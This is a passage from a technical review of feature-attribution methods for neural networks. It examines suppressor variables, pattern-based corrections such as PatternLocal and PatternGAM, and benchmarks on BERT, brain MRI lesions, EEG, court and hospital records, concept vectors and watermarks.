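Wilming and colleagues scored each explanation by the share of importance on the changed words, which is one minus the IME. Training the embeddings improved the explanations most, whether from scratch or from the existing values. Integrated Gradients did best for every version of BERT. No attribution method beat a simple list of covariances between words and labels, which does not depend on the model, although one came close on the small network.

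They conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender stereotypes from its earlier training. A word such as "kitchen" might then receive importance even though it appears equally often in all three versions. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate stereotypes from other effects of training. When all the gendered words changed, training both the embeddings and the attention layers gave worse explanations than training the embeddings but not the attention layers, at almost the same accuracy. If leftover stereotypes were the only problem, training more layers should have helped at least as much. The small network had better explanations, but it has only one attention layer, so its simplicity could be the reason.

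Wilming and colleagues mention suppressors as another possible cause of false positives, but their data were not designed to distinguish suppressors from associations left over from earlier training. If the network uses "kitchen" only because of such an association, the word doesn't help it in this task, and further training can remove the association without reducing accuracy. Further training on the same data would instead reinforce the use of a suppressor, because using it improves accuracy.

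### What removing a suppressor costs

The Gaussian example shows how large the downside can be. Suppose a linear model minimises squared error plus λ times the squared weight on x2, the simplest version of the penalty that Ross and colleagues use. Its weight on x2 relative to x1 is then −0.8/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Weight on x2 relative to x1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 95% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 92% |
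| 3 | −0.2 | 88% |
| 9 | −0.08 | 86% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 84% |

With an unlimited penalty, ordinary gradients correctly give x2 a score of zero. This explanation satisfies both sides of the earlier dispute, since it marks only a feature associated with the label and also describes what the model computes. However, the penalty lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points, a loss that whitening avoids only because the system still uses x2.

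The accuracy lost by giving up x2 depends on how much noise the suppressor can cancel. If the noise terms have a correlation of 0.3, giving it up lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, which many users would accept for a simpler explanation. At a correlation of 0.95, the loss is almost 16 points. Published experiments give little evidence of where real data fall in this range. Clark and colleagues report only that their models passed the 80% threshold, and the higher error on the California data could come from losing suppressors, redundant features or both.

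The relationship between the noise terms can change after training. For example, a new sensor might pick up less of the disturbance. A classifier that subtracts 0.8·x2 is more accurate than one that uses only x1 as long as the correlation between the noise terms stays above 0.4. Below that, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, accuracy falls to 72%, while the classifier without the suppressor stays at 84%. A hospital that expects its equipment to change may therefore have good reason to train without the suppressor, even though the model will be less accurate on the hospital's existing records.

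## Tests on medical, tabular and photographic data

Real data rarely come with a ground-truth mask. Researchers can create one by adding known features to real images, as they have done with brain scans. For recordings of brain activity, they have to compare an explanation with what physiologists would expect. With hospital records, they can measure how each feature relates to the outcome but usually don't know why they are related. With ordinary photographs, they have even less to check an explanation against.

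### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial lesions to magnetic resonance images of about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The lesions are bright spots that resemble white matter hyperintensities, which are common in ageing brains and in some neurodegenerative diseases. Each image shows one brain slice with three to five lesions at random positions. The lesions in a slice are either all round or all irregular, and the task is to classify the slice by lesion shape.

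To make the lesions, Oliveira and colleagues blurred random noise, turned it into black and white blobs and sorted the blobs by compactness:

compactness = 4π · area / perimeter²

A circle scores 1, a square scores 0.79, and a strip eight times as long as it is wide scores 0.31. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. This distinction has no medical meaning. Separating healthy brains from brains with lesions would be a more natural task, but it is hard to say which pixels an explanation should mark in a healthy brain.

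The mask contains the lesion pixels. Oliveira and colleagues point out that pixels outside the lesions could act as suppressors, because they may help a network remove the brain tissue that shows through a lesion. They did not measure whether their networks did this, so importance assigned to pixels outside a lesion could come from a suppressor or from a noisy explanation, as in XAI-TRIS.

The mask also leaves out some informative pixels. A dark notch in a lesion's outline helps distinguish an irregular lesion from a round one, but it lies outside the mask. An explanation that marks the notch scores lower, even though a radiologist describing the shape would probably mention it.

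Oliveira and colleagues avoided masks drawn by experts because these can make a correct explanation look wrong. Experts can overlook features that a network finds, or mark features that only seem relevant because of a confounder or a suppressor.

### Earlier training on photographs or brain scans

Medical data sets are often small, so developers commonly adapt a network already trained on another task. Oliveira and colleagues compared two versions of VGG-16, the image classifier used in the PatternAttribution experiments. One had been trained on ImageNet photographs and the other to predict a person's sex from brain slices without lesions. They then retrained each network on the lesion task, adjusting either only the first block of convolutional layers or progressively more of the network.

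They scored each explanation by precision, as in XAI-TRIS, on 2,371 images that every network classified correctly. All the networks exceeded 90% accuracy except those with only the first block retrained.

The networks first trained on photographs were consistently more accurate, but their explanations were worse for every attribution method when only one or two blocks were retrained. Some DeConvNet maps showed a regular grid over the whole brain. When Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans had better explanations throughout.

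They suggest that the networks kept representations of cats, dogs and other objects that never appear in brain scans, and that these disturbed the backward passes. This resembles the proposed effect of BERT's earlier training. These representations are not suppressors, so a correction designed for suppressors may not remove them.

Precision also ranged from very good to very poor between images for the same method. A doctor usually looks at one patient's map, so a method's average precision gives little assurance about that patient. The experiment covers only one type of network and none of the corrections.

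### PatternLocal on the lesion images

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on these images in the May 2025 version of their paper. They reduced the slices to 128 by 128 pixels and used 2,500 slices each for training, choosing settings and the final test. The 2,500 training slices were too few to reliably estimate a pattern for each of the 16,384 pixels, so they divided each slice into superpixels before applying LIME and PatternLocal. The network was convolutional and more than 90% accurate.

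The table gives the average errors over the test images, first for the whole map and then for only the scores above 0.9. Every map is scaled so that scores lie between −1 and 1. Lower EMD and IME are better.

| Method | EMD, whole map | IME, whole map | EMD, scores above 0.9 | IME, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
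| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Saliency | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

When the whole map was scored, PatternLocal beat only LIME, and about 97% of the importance it assigned lay outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the many superpixels with moderate scores, which add up to a large error even though a reader would ignore them. They consider scoring with the cut-off more realistic because people often look only at the most important superpixels.

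That is a reasonable description of how people read heat maps, but the cut-off affects the methods differently. PatternLocal keeps an average of 2.5 superpixels per slice, while a method that scores single pixels may keep only a few pixels. Its EMD then rises if those pixels miss some of the lesions. Suppose a slice has three equal lesions, each 40 pixels from the others, and the explanation marks one pixel inside one of them. Two thirds of the importance would have to move 40 pixels, which gives an EMD of about 0.15 even though the explanation marks nothing outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.166 after the cut-off.

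The IME has the opposite bias. If a superpixel is five times as large as the lesion inside it, even choosing the right superpixel gives an IME of 0.8. PatternLocal's 0.827 may therefore come largely from the size of its patches. Integrated Gradients averaged lower, at 0.538, but with a standard deviation of 0.428. Gjølbye and colleagues explain that its few highest scores were in the right place only about half the time.

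PatternLocal does not improve EMD for a user who can choose how to display each method, because Integrated Gradients already reaches 0.101 with its whole map. Integrated Gradients also has a lower IME than PatternLocal, with or without the cut-off. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks therefore does not hold for the brain scans. A fairer comparison would average every method's scores over the same superpixels and then keep the same number of superpixels for each. It would also try several cut-offs, since the paper gives results only for 0.9.

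The comparison with LIME is more favourable and easier to interpret, because both methods start with a linear surrogate and score the same kind of patches. PatternLocal's EMD is about half of LIME's after the cut-off, so converting the weights into a pattern probably helped to put the highest scores nearer the lesions. It is less clear that it did so by removing suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues describe each image as

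image = brain · (1 − lesion) + 0.5 · lesion

Here "lesion" is 1 inside a lesion, between 0 and 1 at its softened edge and 0 elsewhere. Inside a lesion, this formula completely replaces the tissue with a uniform value of 0.5. The surrounding pixels then have no tissue to cancel there, although they could still help the network distinguish a lesion from tissue of the same brightness. Oliveira and colleagues instead describe multiplying the lesions with the brain image, which would leave the tissue visible and give suppressors a larger role.

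The random positions also make the task harder for PatternLocal, which needs aligned images, because the anatomy in these slices is roughly aligned but the lesions are not. If a lesion fills one of 100 superpixels and a slice contains four lesions, any given superpixel has a lesion in only 4% of the training slices. PatternLocal then calculates its pattern from covariances that mostly describe how normal anatomy varies between people. A test with lesions that always appear in the same region would show how much this matters.

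### Imagined movements in brain recordings

The version that Gjølbye and colleagues published at NeurIPS adds an experiment with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Participants imagined making movements, a task often used for brain–computer interfaces. Imagining a movement of one hand normally changes activity over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. These recordings contain no planted signal, so there is no mask to compare the explanations with. Gjølbye and colleagues instead describe PatternLocal's explanations as "physiologically plausible".

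One way to measure a map's plausibility is to test how well a single dipole, a small current source in the brain, could produce it. An online summary of the paper by Gjølbye and colleagues, which should be treated with some caution, reports an average fit of 0.756 for PatternLocal and 0.604 for LIME. The raw recordings scored 0.738 without any explanation method.

If those figures are right, PatternLocal's maps look about as much like brain activity as the recordings do. This is to be expected, because activation patterns reflect how electrical activity spreads through the head, as they did in the 2013 recordings. Weights can have any shape that cancels noise, so LIME's lower score does not show that it misdescribes the network.

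Even random weights can produce a plausible pattern. Suppose a cap has 64 electrodes, and one brain source contributes one and a half times as much variance to an average electrode as the sensor noise, which is independent between electrodes. The covariance matrix is then

Σ = 96·m·mᵀ + I

Here m is the source's map on the scalp, scaled to length 1, and the noise variance is 1. Multiplying a typical random weight vector by Σ gives a map with 99% of its squared length along m. A single dipole would fit this map almost perfectly, even though the weights did not come from a trained network. With several strong sources, the result would mix their maps and a single dipole would fit it less well, but it would still look more physiological than the weights.

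A plausible map can also hide a flaw in the network. Participants may move their eyes towards the side they are imagining, which produces strong electrical signals at the front of the head. A network could classify the recordings partly from those signals. A correct explanation would then look implausible because it marked electrodes near the eyes, and readers might trust an incorrect one that marked only the motor cortex. The eye signals are not suppressors here, because they are associated with the target.

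Measuring plausibility more precisely does not remove this difficulty. *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance* (2024) measures the distance between a relevance map and the brain areas that neuroscience links to imagined movement. Others can reproduce this score, but it still improves when the map agrees with existing knowledge, regardless of what the network uses.

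Plausibility is more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them. If a method repeatedly marks electrodes that could not have recorded the relevant activity, either the network or the method needs checking. A stronger test would add a known disturbance to real recordings, at the same strength for every imagined movement, and check whether the network uses it and whether the explanation leaves it out.

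### Court and hospital records

Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM, their correction for additive models, to two real datasets. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Florida, including whether they were rearrested within two years. MIMIC-IV contains patient records from a hospital in Boston. They report that the correction separates information about the target from suppression effects that would mislead readers of the usual curves.

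In tables of this kind, unlike in brain scans, a feature such as age or a blood test has the same meaning in every row, so one can measure its association with the outcome directly. In 10,000 records, a feature unrelated to the outcome will typically have a correlation of about 0.01 by chance, and a larger value suggests a real association. This test doesn't need a mask, and it checks for the association that the statistical association property requires.

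But agreement between PatternGAM and such a check is weak evidence for the method, because PatternGAM refits each curve to the target separately and is therefore itself close to a test of single-feature association. It is most useful when someone already has an additive model and wants to know which of its curves are steep because of suppression. If a steep curve becomes flat after the refit, either the feature is a suppressor or its association with the target has a different shape from the original curve.

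How useful the correction is for court records depends on the question. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, so its residents have on average one more recorded conviction than equally law-abiding people elsewhere. A model could correct for this:

log odds of re-arrest = 0.5 · convictions − 0.5 · neighbourhood − 1.5

The neighbourhood variable is 1 for residents of the heavily patrolled area and 0 for everyone else. If residents and non-residents are equally likely to be arrested again, the variable is a suppressor, and PatternGAM gives it no importance. A reader would no longer take the neighbourhood curve as evidence that living there reduces crime. But the model still predicts a 50% risk for a non-resident with three convictions and 38% for a resident with the same number. A lawyer who wants to know whether the neighbourhood changes a defendant's score needs the original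 curve.

The example also assumes that heavier patrols do not affect the outcome. In practice, they would probably also lead to more new arrests, which would associate the neighbourhood with the target. PatternGAM would then be correct to keep the neighbourhood by the statistical standard, but the neighbourhood's importance would reflect policing as well as behaviour.

Similarly, if doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the drug is associated with death in hospital records even if it saves lives, and PatternGAM does not remove this association.

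### Body mass index and diabetes

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley uses causal information to compute Shapley values. Their case of body mass index and diabetes is harder than the earlier breakfast example, because body mass index is informative about diabetes and also helps interpret other measurements. An invented example shows how these two roles can conflict.

Suppose half of all patients have a high body mass index, and 20% of them have diabetes, compared with 10% of the others. Their glucose readings follow

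G = 85 + 20·B + 40·Y + U

Here B is 1 for a high body mass index, Y is 1 for diabetes and U is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20. Among patients with a reading of 125, 20% of those with a high body mass index have diabetes, compared with 45% of the others. The association reverses because a high body mass index can also explain a high reading.

For a patient with a high body mass index and a reading of 125, the ordinary Shapley value for body mass is

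½(0.20 − 0.15) + ½(0.20 − 0.27) ≈ −0.01

It suggests that the patient's weight slightly lowers the risk. cc-Shapley sets the reading by hand, which removes its connection to body mass and diabetes. Both differences are then 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the value is also 0.05. Its sign matches the direction of the association in the whole population.

The example works because its causal diagram is known. In real patients, body mass and diabetes influence each other over time, since untreated diabetes can cause weight loss and some treatments cause weight gain. A diagram with one arrow between them has to refer to measurements taken at particular times, and hospital records do not always make those times clear. The records also contain no correct attribution to compare the result with. An attribution that agrees with medical knowledge supports the diagram and the method together, but if it disagreed,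 either could be at fault.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution on photographs

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues tested the earliest corrections for deep networks on ordinary photographs. They fitted patterns to VGG-16 with ImageNet and judged the heat maps by eye and with a deletion test. For the deletion test, they divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by importance, and replaced up to 100 of them (about 16% of the picture), each with its own average colour.

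Following PatternAttribution with separate patterns for active and inactive neurons reduced the network's confidence in its original prediction fastest, by a large margin. The simpler version, with one linear pattern per neuron, was less effective than using the whole input as the signal, as basic layer-wise relevance propagation does.

This result shows that PatternAttribution found areas the network relied on, but not that it left out suppressors, because marking suppressors improves a method's score on deletion tests. If VGG-16 used many suppressors in these photographs, leaving them out should have lowered PatternAttribution's score relative to methods that marked them. Its clear lead may mean that suppressors mattered little in these photographs, that it still marked them, or that it was better at finding objects by enough to outweigh any loss.

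PatternAttribution depends less on photographs being aligned in convolutional layers, because the same small filter and pattern apply at every position. But the deletion test does not settle Sixt and colleagues' objection that PatternAttribution's maps barely depend on VGG-16's later layers.

### Patterns for concepts inside a network

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues apply the activation pattern to concepts instead of pixels. A concept might be a ruler beside a skin lesion. If doctors mostly photograph suspicious lesions with a ruler, a network could learn to use the ruler as a shortcut. To represent this concept, researchers usually collect images with and without rulers, record a layer's activations for each image and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector, a direction in the layer that is supposed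 to represent rulers.

These weights also have to cancel noise, so Pahde and colleagues replace them with a pattern. If t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, the entry for activation aj is

hj = Cov(aj, t) / Var(t)

For a label that is 0 or 1, the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The calculation uses the true concept labels, so the vector does not depend on how well a classifier fits.

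In the earlier Gaussian example, let the label be the concept and let x1 and x2 be two activations. The usual vector is proportional to (1, −0.8), and the pattern is proportional to (1, 0). Suppose the later layers respond only to x2, which contains no information about the concept. A sensitivity test moves the activations along a chosen direction and measures the change in the output. Moving one unit along the usual vector changes x2 by −0.62, so the network appears to respond to the concept. Moving along the pattern leaves x2 unchanged, so the test no longer gives a false positive, in which a whole concept is wrongly said to influence the network.

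The choice also matters when developers try to remove a shortcut by deleting its direction from the activations. If they delete the direction (1, −0.8), a linear classifier can still detect the concept with 68% accuracy. Deleting the pattern's direction instead leaves only x2 and reduces the accuracy to 50%, but it also removes everything else in x1, which could be useful.

Pahde and colleagues tested the vectors on data including X-rays of children's hands, photographs of skin lesions and artificial pictures of birds. They found that patterns matched the true concept directions more closely than classifier weights did. A true direction is the change in an image's activations when the concept is added to it. If the concept is added to randomly chosen images, the difference between group averages estimates the average change, so the pattern has a built-in advantage in this comparison. Success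 at removing shortcuts is more independent evidence.

Using concepts avoids much of the alignment problem, because a layer can represent a ruler in a similar way wherever it appears. But someone has to name the concept and supply labelled examples, and the concept's vector alone does not show which part of a photograph influenced the prediction.

This approach is also easier to apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models. A transformer's attention layers calculate new weights for each input to combine its parts. PatternNet needs one fixed set of weights per neuron, so it has no direct counterpart for these layers. A concept vector needs only a layer's activations, and PatternLocal with LIME needs only the network's outputs. But PatternLocal's tests on small greyscale images provide little evidence of how well it would work with a large transformer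 and colour photographs, whose features are harder to align.

### Watermarks that the network may not need

*Feature salience* reports false positives with a different origin in its watermark experiments. Attribution methods highlighted the watermarked areas whether or not watermarks predicted the class in training, so a map that highlights a watermark does not show that the network learned it as a shortcut.

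Differences in pixel brightness could explain this without suppression. Suppose a network has a tiny, accidental gradient at every pixel. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input give a pixel of brightness 1 twenty times the score of a pixel of brightness 0.05, even if the network is equally sensitive to both. This fits the earlier result with the reversed brightness scale.

PatternLocal could remove a watermark from the explanation or make it more prominent, depending on the training images. If every image has the same watermark in the same place, its pixels never vary, so their covariance with the surrogate's output is zero and they disappear from the explanation. If only half the images have the watermark, its pixels vary together, and the pattern gives each of them the combined weight of the whole mark.

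For example, suppose a watermark covers 100 pixels, each with a random surrogate weight of 0.02 or −0.02, and an informative pixel elsewhere has a weight of 1. The watermark's weights partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.2. If all the pixels have the same variance and the watermark is unrelated to the informative pixel, the pattern gives each watermark pixel a score of about 0.2 instead of 0.02, so the correction makes the false positive ten times as strong. Combining the watermark into one superpixel before fitting the surrogate would prevent this, because the watermark would have only one weight.

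A correction that refits features to the true labels would better handle a watermark unrelated to the class, because the refitted curve would be flat. PatternGAM does this, but only for additive models with aligned features. Such a correction would also give the watermark no importance when a badly trained network responded to it, so someone debugging that network would miss the fault.

One can test whether the network responds to the watermark by comparing its predictions for the same photographs, taken from both classes, with and without the watermark. Neither correction can be used to determine this. If the predictions change, the network is sensitive to the watermark, even if no training image contained one. Otherwise, the importance on the watermark came from the attribution method.
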